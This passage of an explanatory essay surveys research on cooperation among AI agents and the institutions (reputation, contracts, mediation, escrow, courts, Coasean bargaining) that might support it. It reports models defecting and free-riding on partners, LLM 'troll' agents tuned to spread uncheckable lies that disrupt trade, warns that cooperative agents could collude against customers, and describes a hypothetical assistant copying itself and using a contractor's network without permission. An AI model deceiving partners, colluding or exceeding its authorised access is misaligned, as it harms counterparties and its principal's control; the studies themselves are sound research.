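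Reputation failed because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, which left an agent little reason to earn a good record. Showing them more information made the problem worse. Cooperation also tended to rise when another round became less likely, although theory predicts the opposite. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports similarly erratic behaviour among models that answer without reasoning. In one of its games, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% after seeing one round, 99% after three and 0% after five.

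Models did not share the gains equally under contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average than if everyone had defected, though the margin of error is very large. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

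In a further simulation, users kept switching to the models that earned more. Without any remedy, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared from the population and the average score fell to 0.021. The score rose instead to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Reputation did not fit this method because players in the reputation setup have no fixed partners. The result is encouraging because it shows that competition between models can favour cooperation under suitable rules. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, while in a real market somebody could design a new agent to exploit the survivors.

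The ranking of the remedies is also provisional. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the project, that the experiment compared one or two versions of each remedy. The voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracts, and reputation might do better if agents first agreed on what counts as good behaviour. The ranking was nearly reversed in the stag hunt, where both forms of reputation came close to a perfect score and contracts did worst, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen handled them badly. Reputation may be enough when agents only need reassurance that their partner will cooperate, but too weak when they are tempted to cheat.

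The experiment also gave contracts a large advantage because its software saw every action and transferred every payment, making enforcement perfect and free. A real platform would have to establish that the file was empty, then collect the money from a firm that might dispute the claim or be unable to pay. Repetition doesn't depend on this kind of enforcement, so its 0.587 is more impressive than it looks.

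### Do models that reason more cheat more?

In 2025, two groups found that reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, cooperate less than ordinary ones. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had pairs of models from four companies play a single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times each.

| Ordinary model | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
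|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same, with extended thinking | 96 |

The effect was very large for OpenAI and Google and small for the other two. GPT-4o and o1 differ in other ways besides reasoning, but Li and Shirado got a similar result with GPT-4o alone. In a public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when they made it reason in 15 steps.

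Groups of four then played ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games, each with seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. The four ordinary models never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time, explaining in one case that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Another reasoning model, o3-mini at its medium setting, never free-rode but contributed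 only about 11 of its 20 tokens.

Newer results suggest that reasoning is only part of the explanation. In CoopEval, recent models nearly always defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned. But the prompts told them to maximise their own points, which defecting does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, so their results are better evidence of how the models are inclined to behave.

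Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed sharply between versions, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% over several releases of OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. These comparisons are rough because the strongest models played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination, while the smaller ones also played each other.

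An agent that cares only about its own points should defect in a single round. The o1 groups' mistake was to keep defecting over ten rounds, and they earned about a fifth of what the GPT-4o groups did. A model that reasoned better about the whole series of rounds might have cooperated. CoopEval offers some support for this. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.87 and GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o's tendency to cooperate was of little use there because it handled the rules badly. In some of its explanations, it worked out that delegating was the best choice and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

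### Better rules or better dispositions?

One response to these findings is to train models to be more cooperative, and another is to change the rules under which they meet. Tewolde argues for changing the rules, because whoever runs an open platform cannot choose what its participants want or how their developers trained them. The large changes between model versions strengthen this argument. A company that replaces its purchasing agent's model may unintentionally end up with one that treats suppliers quite differently. Generous agents also do badly where nothing protects them. In CoopEval's games without a remedy, GPT-4o scored below zero, which means it would have done better if everyone had defected.

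But rules depend on what someone can observe and enforce. A contract can easily penalise an empty file, but it can do much less about careless cleaning that the buyer discovers six months later, when the firm may have closed. An agent inclined to do careful work anyway would be valuable here, as would one that still cooperates in the last round. When a group has to fund its own enforcement, someone must also be willing to pay, and reasoning models do not always do so. When Li and Shirado let models pay to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59.

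A cooperative disposition has drawbacks for the principal. An agent that is too accommodating gives away its principal's money, and the principal may replace it with a tougher one. The same disposition could also help agents collude against their customers.

Rules seem the better first remedy wherever software can check what each party did, because they work even when agents are selfish and they keep generous agents from being driven out. Where software can't check this, a principal may benefit from using an honest agent, because partners who know that the agent will not cheat them can offer it work that no contract could fully specify. This requires that partners can tell which agent they are dealing with.

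## What do strangers need before they can deal safely?

Repeated dealing and reputation both work only if traders can recognise a cheat when they meet again. Suppose 10,000 firms each make one deal a day with a random partner. Any two firms then meet about once every 27 years, so a firm's threat never to deal with a cheat again is almost no deterrent. The other firms must also refuse to deal with the cheat, which means they must hear about the cheating and be able to recognise the firm that cheated.

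AI agents make it harder for strangers to deal safely. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) notes that, unlike human traders, AI agents can be copied perfectly and created or deleted instantly. The paper presents these features as advantages, since a market can add sellers the moment demand rises. But a dishonest firm could also create a thousand sellers, cheat one customer with each and delete them all.

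### What a free change of name costs everyone else

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a market in which anyone can take a new name for free. Traders meet at random. Two honest traders earn 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. In each period some traders leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but a trader who switches to a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

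If names were permanent, traders could welcome newcomers and punish only known cheats. But when traders can change names freely, one can cheat, gain the extra 1, and return next period under a new name to be welcomed as a newcomer.

One way to stop this is for established traders to cheat newcomers part of the time. Newcomers put up with it because they will be established themselves one period later. If a tenth of the traders leave in each period, established traders have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer then expects to earn 1.1 less in its first period than an established trader does, which is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating, given the one-in-ten chance that a cheater leaves before taking that loss.

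These dues are wasteful, because the newcomer loses 2 and the established trader gains only 1. If α is the share of traders who leave each period, the average payoff falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is a loss of 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth leave. Above about 38%, the scheme breaks down, because even cheating every newcomer would not cost them enough. A market where most agents exist for a single task would be far past that point.

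Dues are usually milder in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but sent them to established buyers at once.

A subtler rule than dues would distrust newcomers only if someone had cheated in the previous period. In a large market someone always has, even if only by mistake. Friedman and Resnick prove that with even a small rate of mistakes or malice, no equilibrium in a large market does significantly better than dues.

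Entry fees avoid the waste but keep poorer traders out. If a rich trader minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one does, the fee must be more than 100 to deter the rich trader from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor trader who can expect to earn 10 during its whole time in the market would pay at most 10 to enter.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market, and they describe how to do this without revealing who is behind it. In their analogy, a trader puts the pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks the signature, confirms that the trader has not already had a pseudonym certified for that market, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym. Encryption can achieve the same result. Other traders can then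 see that the pseudonym is its owner's only one in that market, and even the intermediary does not know whose it is.

Certificates for AI agents would have to go to the agents' owners. A company can start a thousand agents in a minute, so one certificate per agent would restrain nobody. One per company is better, although a determined cheat can still register new companies.

### Judges who cannot seize anything

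Even when everyone has a permanent name, traders still need a way to learn who has cheated. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a judge who solves this problem without police. They drew on the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants from distant places promised each other later deliveries and payments. A judge at the fair could not seize a merchant's goods once the merchant had gone home.

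In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody else sees what happens between them. Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 10, cheating an honest partner earns 20, and each deal has a 90% chance of leading to another. The system then has five steps:

1. **Query.** Before dealing, each trader pays the judge 1 to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. A trader who skips this cannot appeal later, so its partner will cheat it. Skipping saves 1 and loses 10.
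2. **Trade.** An honest trader earns 10. If the judge awards victims 15, a cheat keeps only 20 − 15 = 5.
3. **Appeal.** The victim pays 5 for a hearing and receives 15.
4. **Payment.** Nobody can force the cheat to pay. But a trader in good standing expects nine more deals that earn 9 each after the query, or 81 in total, so paying 15 is worth it.
5. **Exclusion.** The judge records anyone who does not pay. Such a trader has nothing more to lose and will cheat its next partner, so the partner protects itself by refusing to deal.

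The award must be at least 10, or cheating would be profitable, and at most 81, or the cheater would refuse to pay. It must also cover the cost of the appeal. If these conditions hold, nobody cheats, and traders bear only the cost of the query. The judge doesn't need to publish anyone's full history, because a new partner only has to know whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. For software, such a query could cost very little.

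The scheme fails if new names are cheap, because a trader who owes 15 will buy a new name for 2 instead of paying his debt. The judge could also be corrupt. For example, he could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to put a false judgment on the trader's record. Milgrom and colleagues show that the income from future business can deter a judge from some threats of this kind, but they do not claim that it deters all of them.

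Historians have disputed the medieval story. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that private arrangements did not enforce the contracts made at the fairs. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and a public court sat at each one. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the wider story of a separate merchants' law a myth and argues that merchants had little need for such a law.

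The incentives in the model do not depend on who employs the judge, and Milgrom and colleagues allowed that he might be a local official. But the objections undermine the fairs as evidence that merchants once managed without public authority. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reach a similar conclusion about the general claim that private institutions successfully replaced public ones in past societies. Anyone who cites the fairs to support purely private courts for AI agents is therefore relying on the theory alone.

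### Who is the trader when agents can be copied?

A judge must also know whom to rule against. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to authorising it.

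Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification links each action to a human principal. *Thick* identification picks out individual AI agents as actors with stable goals of their own, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They think the law will need both, because agents will increasingly do things that their owners don't know about and couldn't easily prevent.

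Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold money, sign contracts and appear in court, but its actions count in law only with its digital certificate. The AI manager can give subordinate agents narrow permissions, such as the right to spend 100 on data. The manager needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has reason to keep the certificate away from copies of itself that might have different goals. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that are careless with their certificates to lose their money and disappear. In the long run, they expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

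Nobody has tested this prediction about incentives. A fine can also take only what the A-corp owns, so it does little to deter one with 100 in its account from causing damage of 10,000. The A-corp may even move the 100 elsewhere before the hearing. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough owners to adopt the form voluntarily, so they discuss legal mandates.

The law could treat copies in other ways. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue that human institutions are a small sample of possible institutions, because they assume that participants cannot copy their skills and that each remains one person. They simulated the same act of copying under three sets of rules.

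| Status of the copy | Who owes the work | Who gets the payment |
|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed skill, which a temporary program without an account carries out | The temporary program | The original's owner |
| Successor within the original's "lineage" | The whole lineage jointly | The member that does the work |

Sixteen providers and sixteen copies completed 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers. The technical work was identical in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40. The simulation shows that software can run all three institutions. Gurney and Morstatter draw no conclusion about efficiency or incentives. Because every task succeeded, the runs also did not test who is responsible for a failure.

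The rules would matter most to a stranger in that situation. Suppose a copy of the data firm's agent takes on a job and delivers nothing. If the copy counts as a new supplier, it has no history and perhaps no money, which is the same problem that easily replaced pseudonyms create. Under the licence, the duty belongs to a temporary program that never had an account and no longer exists. The lineage rule serves the customer best if at least one other member can do the work, because the other members still owe it.

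### Identity, payment and liability for AI agents

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that legal identity for people is an invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and a modern firm must register before it can sue or be sued. In December 2025, they judged that AI agents lacked equivalent infrastructure. The table shows what the logistics company and the data firm, as strangers, would need before trading the dataset at a price of 75.

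| Part | Purpose in the dataset sale | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Links each agent to a company that a court can reach | Registers of companies, but no general register of agents |
| Limited permissions | Lets the buyer's agent spend up to 100, on data only | Ordinary access controls and spending caps |
| Payment authorisation | Proves that the buyer's company approved the payment | New protocols from payment and technology companies |
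| Escrow | Holds the 75 until the file arrives and passes checks | Established services, which Friedman and Resnick thought costly to use |
| Records | Warn the next buyer about an unpaid judgment | Each platform's own ratings |
| Dispute resolution | Decides whether a poor file counts as delivery | Platform procedures, arbitration and courts |
| Insurance | Pays the buyer if the data firm goes bankrupt | Business insurance, which can make the insured less careful |

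Companies have moved fastest on payments. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy, and the merchant can check it. Visa followed a month later with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which shopping agents sign their requests so that shops can distinguish them from unknown bots. Both protocols help a seller trust a buyer's agent, but they do much less to assure a buyer that the file they are paying for won't be empty.

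The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The logistics company therefore can't escape the deal just because nobody there read it.

It is less clear who pays when an agent does something its principal never intended. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was easy because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer such questions. Codreanu (2026) observes in *Cooperation After the Algorithm* that an AI system has no liability, so people and institutions bear nearly all the remaining risk.

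Hadfield and Koh explain why simply making the principal liable for everything would strain existing law. Few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal usually answers only for what falls within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority almost without limits. The other route they describe is to let agents sue, be sued and hold assets that a court can seize, as a corporation does. (Whether AI systems should have rights for their own sake is a separate question.)

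Records raise design questions too. A permanent blacklist punishes an accidental breach forever, and very long records can leave all the business with a few agents that happened to start early. Falsified records may do more damage. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 result by Pei that when players can falsify their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, though it can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives. An honest agent's owner might also sell its name to a cheat, or replace the model behind the name with one that behaves differently, and the record would still look excellent.

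### A marketplace with a growing number of cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested several of these parts on 18 agents that all used the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods, with six agents per good. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed, but gained nothing from consuming its own good. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore earned 6 − 2 = 4 points in a round. In any trade, an agent could deliver, refuse, or take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing. The prompts told the agents to care only about their own points.

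Each market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added "trolls", programs that always cheat, in three waves: four after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 traders were trolls. The score adds up the average honest agent's points over all rounds.

| Rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software carries out both sides of a trade if both agents delegate to it | 1,556 |
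| Network rewiring | Agents cut links to cheats and ask for new partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | A monitoring program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | No formal rule | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint costs 1, a guilty agent pays 5 and the victim receives 3 | 852 |
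| Private sanctions | An agent spends 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

Mediation scored 29% higher than communication alone, and its score per round rose as the trolls arrived. Four of the seven formal rules did worse than having no formal rule.

Even in the market without formal rules, though, repeated dealing already gave agents much of the protection they needed. Each agent traded with the same seven to nine neighbours for 200 rounds and saw a summary of all its past dealings with each. The trolls also could not change their names. The experiment therefore covers strangers who arrive among neighbours and stay recognisable, which is an easier problem than Friedman and Resnick's.

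Contracts had done best in CoopEval, where one vote settled the terms. Here the agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, which was too much paperwork for small trades. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without formal rules. They rejected or ignored about 1,450 of 4,817 contracts, and broke 21% of those that came due.

The court's failure is harder to explain. A victim with a good case gained 3 − 1 = 2 by complaining, so the appeal condition from the medieval model held. Ng and Shen think the fee and the fine for false complaints discouraged agents from complaining. But in the first 50 rounds, before any troll arrived, this market scored 206 points, against 318 for the market without formal rules, so unpunished trolls can't explain that gap. Each rule had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

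Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with trolls that themselves used DeepSeek-V3, and improved the trolls' instructions over six versions. The most harmful version cited a real trade and added a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. It also flooded agents with tempting offers. Honest agents traded 28.5% less with each other in rounds 51 to 100, and the total score fell by 13%, to 1,350. A mediator protects only the trades that agents bring to it, so it can't protect against lies that stop them from trading.

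The conclusion that mediation is "bent but not broken" needs more runs to support it. The first and crudest attack raised the score by 14%, more than the best attack lowered it. Ng and Shen suggest that the trolls in that first attack accidentally gave honest agents more chances to trade. The increase could also be chance, if scores vary this much between identical runs. They did not try the attacks on the other rules, so nobody knows whether those rules would have held up worse. The mediator was also free, honest and impossible to hack, because it was part of the simulation.

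### Code or courts?

Escrow is the nearest real equivalent of that mediator. A program can enforce the deal by holding the buyer's 75, checking the file and releasing the money within seconds, even if the companies are in countries whose courts would never hear such a small case. If the seller also leaves a deposit larger than what it could gain by cheating, the buyer hardly needs to know who the seller is. But a deposit, like an entry fee, shuts out honest traders who cannot afford it.

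Code can enforce only what it can check, and a seller who invents plausible traffic counts may pass every test. Someone then has to look at the evidence and decide who gets the deposit, so the parties again need a judge, and a way to keep that judge honest.

A court can hear evidence, correct a program's mistake and seize property that nobody placed in escrow. Hadfield and Koh argue that well-functioning markets exist only with many legal rules, including those on property, contract and agency, but they also say that private record-keeping and exclusion played a large part in earlier commerce. For agents, they want digital institutions that can settle disputes themselves.

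The amount a cheat could gain seems the best guide to which kind of enforcement to use. In the five-step example, a private judge could deter any fraud that gains less than 81, because a cheat loses 81 by being excluded from the market. No sensible company would go to court over such a sum. But exclusion would not deter a fraud that gains 500, or any fraud by an agent whose owner plans to delete it tomorrow. Deterring those frauds requires a deposit or a court that can seize the owner's other property.

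In arbitration, companies choose a private judge in advance, and courts in most countries will enforce the ruling under the New York Convention of 1958. This could also work for AI agents, provided that an agent's certificate can be traced to a person or company with assets that a court can seize.

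## Could cheap AI bargaining replace rules set from above?

Escrow and courts protect people who have made a deal, but someone who lives beside a noisy data centre has no deal with it. Governments usually protect such people with a general rule, such as a ban on loud machines at night. Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the two sides could settle such conflicts themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

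Coase described this kind of harm as reciprocal. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would spare the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so the economic question is which harm is greater. Coase concluded that if rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, bargaining leads to the outcome that maximises the value of production. This result, which economists later called the *Coase theorem*, holds whoever has the right, although who pays still depends on who has it.

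Suppose a data centre gains 100 from running at night, and each of its five neighbours loses 30 from the noise. The neighbours lose 150 in total, so the efficient outcome is for the data centre not to run at night.

If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the data centre needs the consent of all five. Even if each accepted the minimum of 30, it would pay 150 to gain 100, so it stays off.

If the data centre has the right to run, the neighbours can pay it to stop. It will accept anything above 100, and together they would pay up to 150. If each neighbour pays 24, the data centre receives 120, and each neighbour is 6 better off than with the noise.

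| | Machines at night | Data centre | Each neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours hold the right | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centre holds the right, neighbours pay | Off | +120 | −24 | 0 |
| Data centre holds the right, no deal | On | +100 | −30 | −50 |

This works because turning down a payment costs as much as making one. In Coase's main example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, he gives up the $3 the farmer would have paid him to keep only two.

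Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". If transaction costs in the data centre's case are 60, nobody will make a deal that gains 50, and the machines run. Coase thought government regulation might then do better, especially where many people are involved, as with smoke. He also believed economists tended to overestimate the advantages of regulation.

### What AI agents might change

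If AI agents cut the transaction costs from 60 to 5, the neighbours would pay for quiet. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Because an agent also costs little to run, it can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. For example, it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

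Shahidi and colleagues leave superintelligent AI out of their analysis and say that the net effect on welfare remains an empirical question. They also expect agents to do worse where preferences have many dimensions, so an agent should be better at selling a home than at choosing one.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious proposal in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines a personal agent that broadcasts a price for diesel trucks to enter the street because its user's child has asthma. A truck's agent then pays the residents or takes another route, while an ambulance passes free. In a London neighbourhood that closed its roads to cars at certain hours, taxis could pay a fee to cut through. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for extra pollution.

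Krier would keep the state but have it stop planning and become a "framework guarantor", which defines rights, enforces contracts and protects people from violence. He would also settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of willingness to pay. But in his own example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building, that question is settled by price.

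### The neighbour who refuses

Suppose the data centre fits quieter fans, which cut each neighbour's loss from 30 to 12. The neighbours' total loss from running is now 60 and the gain is still 100, so running is efficient. The neighbours have a right to quiet, and all five must agree.

Four of the five neighbours sign for 15 each, on condition that the fifth signs too, which leaves the data centre with 40. The fifth also loses only 12, but can demand 39. If the data centre had already paid the other four and couldn't get the money back, the fifth could demand 99. Signing last pays best, so everyone has a reason to wait. If all five hold out for 25 each, the total is 125, the deal fails, and the surplus of 40 is lost.

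Cheap communication does little to solve this *holdout* problem and may make it worse. People often settle because they are tired of haggling, but an AI agent can keep refusing for a year at almost no cost.

The data centre also can't tell a neighbour who is bluffing from one who works night shifts and really does lose 39. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when values are hidden, no rule always produces every worthwhile trade, even between two parties. Krier suggests that cryptography could let agents communicate preferences without exposing private data. That would keep a neighbour's figure private but couldn't show that it is honest, because there is no record of how much somebody minds a noise.

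Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so members who overstate their minimum risk losing the deal without raising their payment.

This works only if members' figures don't affect the price. For instance, the data centre could offer 75, and the club could accept if no member's minimum is above an equal share of 15. If each member loses 12, the deal goes through and nobody gains by lying. But if one neighbour sleeps badly and loses 24 while the other four lose 9 each, the club rejects the deal. The losses still total 60, but even an equal share of the full 100 would give that neighbour only 20. Paying that neighbour more would solve this, but it would also give every member a reason to exaggerate their loss.

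Agreement is harder to reach when more neighbours must accept. If each neighbour independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given share, all five accept 59% of the time, but fifty neighbours all accept only 0.5% of the time. More traders make a call market more efficient because any one of them is replaceable, but here no one can stand in for a neighbour who refuses.

Krier therefore adds two penalties. Owners who name a price would regularly pay a percentage of it, as under a *Harberger tax*, and a coalition that blocks a project would compensate the people who would have gained from it. These penalties would discourage bluffing, but a neighbour who truly loses 24 would pay twice the fee of one who loses 12. Someone who refuses an offer could also end up poorer than before it was made, so the exchange wouldn't be voluntary. Both penalties require somebody with the power to collect the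 money.

### Threats and broken coalitions

Coase saw that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay more for shrinking it. He treated this as manoeuvring before an agreement and thought it would not change the eventual size of the herd. Others took it more seriously. In 1964 the economist Stanislaw Wellisz joked that the analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects" for anyone who is enough of a nuisance, as Medema (2020) recounts in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*.

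Suppose a firm with no use for night-time power has the right to make noise. It spends 40 on an old generator and threatens to run it, which would cost the neighbours 150. They pay the firm 100 not to. The firm makes a profit of 60, and the 40 spent on the generator is wasted. AI agents could make such threats easier by working out whom to target and how much they would pay.

According to Medema, defenders of the theorem reply that blackmail is inefficient only if it uses up resources, and that fully specified rights rule it out. The second reply seems right for the generator, which would be useless as a threat if the neighbours had a right to quiet. But the rights have to rule out threats from both sides. If noisy firms must compensate their neighbours, someone can threaten to move in next door unless the firm pays him.

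Bargaining among three or more parties can also fail to settle, even when nobody bluffs. In an example that Medema takes from Aivazian and Callen, firms A and B have the right to pollute, and their pollution harms C. A and B can earn $15,000 together, A and C $31,000, B and C $36,000, and all three $40,000. A deal among all three is stable only if every pair gets at least what it could earn by leaving. Those minimums total $82,000 and count each firm's share twice, so a stable deal requires at least $41,000, which is $1,000 more than the three firms can earn. Under any division of the $40,000, two firms can do better by breaking away, and the third can then split them up by offering one of them more.

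Economists call this an *empty core*. Bargaining without transaction costs makes the problem worse, since the firms can keep switching partners forever. Coase replied that the firms would sign binding contracts with penalties. Medema also cites a calculation by Robson that bargaining would still succeed five times in six if all payoffs were equally likely. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* found more inefficient agreements and more switching in the laboratory when the core was empty, especially when property rights were poorly defined. Agents that negotiate without transaction costs would therefore need a rule for when a deal becomes final.

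### Unclear rights, empty pockets and absent people

Suppose it is unclear whether the data centre has the legal right to run at night, and each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning in court. If the data centre won, the neighbours would pay it about 125 to stay quiet, so it expects to get 100 from going to court, while the neighbours expect to pay only 25. They will settle only if their combined legal costs would be more than 75. Cheap AI lawyers would reduce the cost of contracts, but they would also reduce the cost of lawsuits, which would remove one of the main reasons to settle.

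Clear rights do not help people who cannot pay. In the original example, the fans cause each neighbour a loss of 30. If the data centre has the right to run and each neighbour can afford only 15, the neighbours can together offer 75, which is less than 100, so the machines run. If the same neighbours held the right, they would refuse anything below 150 and the machines would stay off. The outcome depends on who holds the right, contrary to the simple version of the theorem.

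Krier accepts this point. He writes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, and calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them. For people who can't afford an agent, he suggests public vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power. A voucher would get the neighbours a better negotiator, but they still couldn't pay more than the 15 they have.

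People who are not yet born can't bargain. If the data centre drains the local groundwater, the residents of 2090 have no agent to negotiate a price for them. Today's homeowners have some reason to protect them, since a house with a dry well sells for less, but only as far as buyers foresee the problem. A government could appoint an agent for future residents, but somebody alive today would still have to decide what it should ask for.

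### New costs, and the evidence so far

Some transaction costs are useful. Writing a job application used to take an evening, so sending one was evidence that the applicant was interested. Shahidi and colleagues point out in a September 2025 draft that AI has made customised applications so easy to write that employers receive too many to screen properly. They note that many firms report several times more applications than in previous years. A system for noise complaints could become congested in the same way if every resident's agent filed a claim for every passing truck.

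Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions cost money again, for example by charging for each social media post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. Sellers may also make prices harder to compare as buyers' agents get better at comparing them. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

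False identities would be another problem. If the data centre pays each neighbour 15, a household has a reason to register as three. It also matters who supplies the agents. Shahidi and colleagues compare agents a platform lends its users to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Such agents are convenient, but they may steer people towards what suits the platform.

Evidence from 2026 gives only limited support to the hope that agents could bargain routinely. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let self-interested language-model agents write and carry out their own contracts in a task where they bargained over resources. Across a range of models, the agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings. Disputes over noise or smoke are rarely symmetric, though results from trading resources may not predict how agents would handle them.

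*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey from January 2026, describes work by Scheid and colleagues on pairs of agents that must learn from experience what each action earns. Without property rights, such agents may be unable to reach the best total outcome, because each ignores its effect on the other. Suitable payments between them restore a version of Coase's result. This supports Coase's argument in the two-party case, including its requirement that property rights be settled first.

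*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which bargaining among many parties fails. In the model, firms that automate reduce demand for other firms' products. Giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with her employer doesn't help, because the harm falls on firms outside the negotiation. Bargaining among the firms themselves would include the right parties, but an agreement among all of them would not hold. The result depends on how much of the harm actually falls on other firms.

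### Which rules could bargaining replace?

Before the data centre's agent can make an offer, somebody has to decide who holds the right, who counts as a neighbour, which threats are illegal, and when an agreement becomes binding. Agents can help people debate these rules, and can trade rights once the rules exist. They can't replace the rules by bargaining, because until the rules exist nobody knows which rights can be traded.

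Krier says that bargaining can put a price on diesel fumes or a blocked view but not on a method for making a devastating pathogen, and that the state must prohibit such risks outright. Bargaining fails there because a person who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and the potential victims include everybody.

Bargaining could more plausibly replace detailed rules where the harm is small, local and reversible, as with delivery hours, taxi routes or a night of loud repairs. A council sets one rule for every street partly because it can't find out what the residents of each street would prefer. Where only a few people are affected and everyone knows who they are, their agents might negotiate something better than the council's rule.

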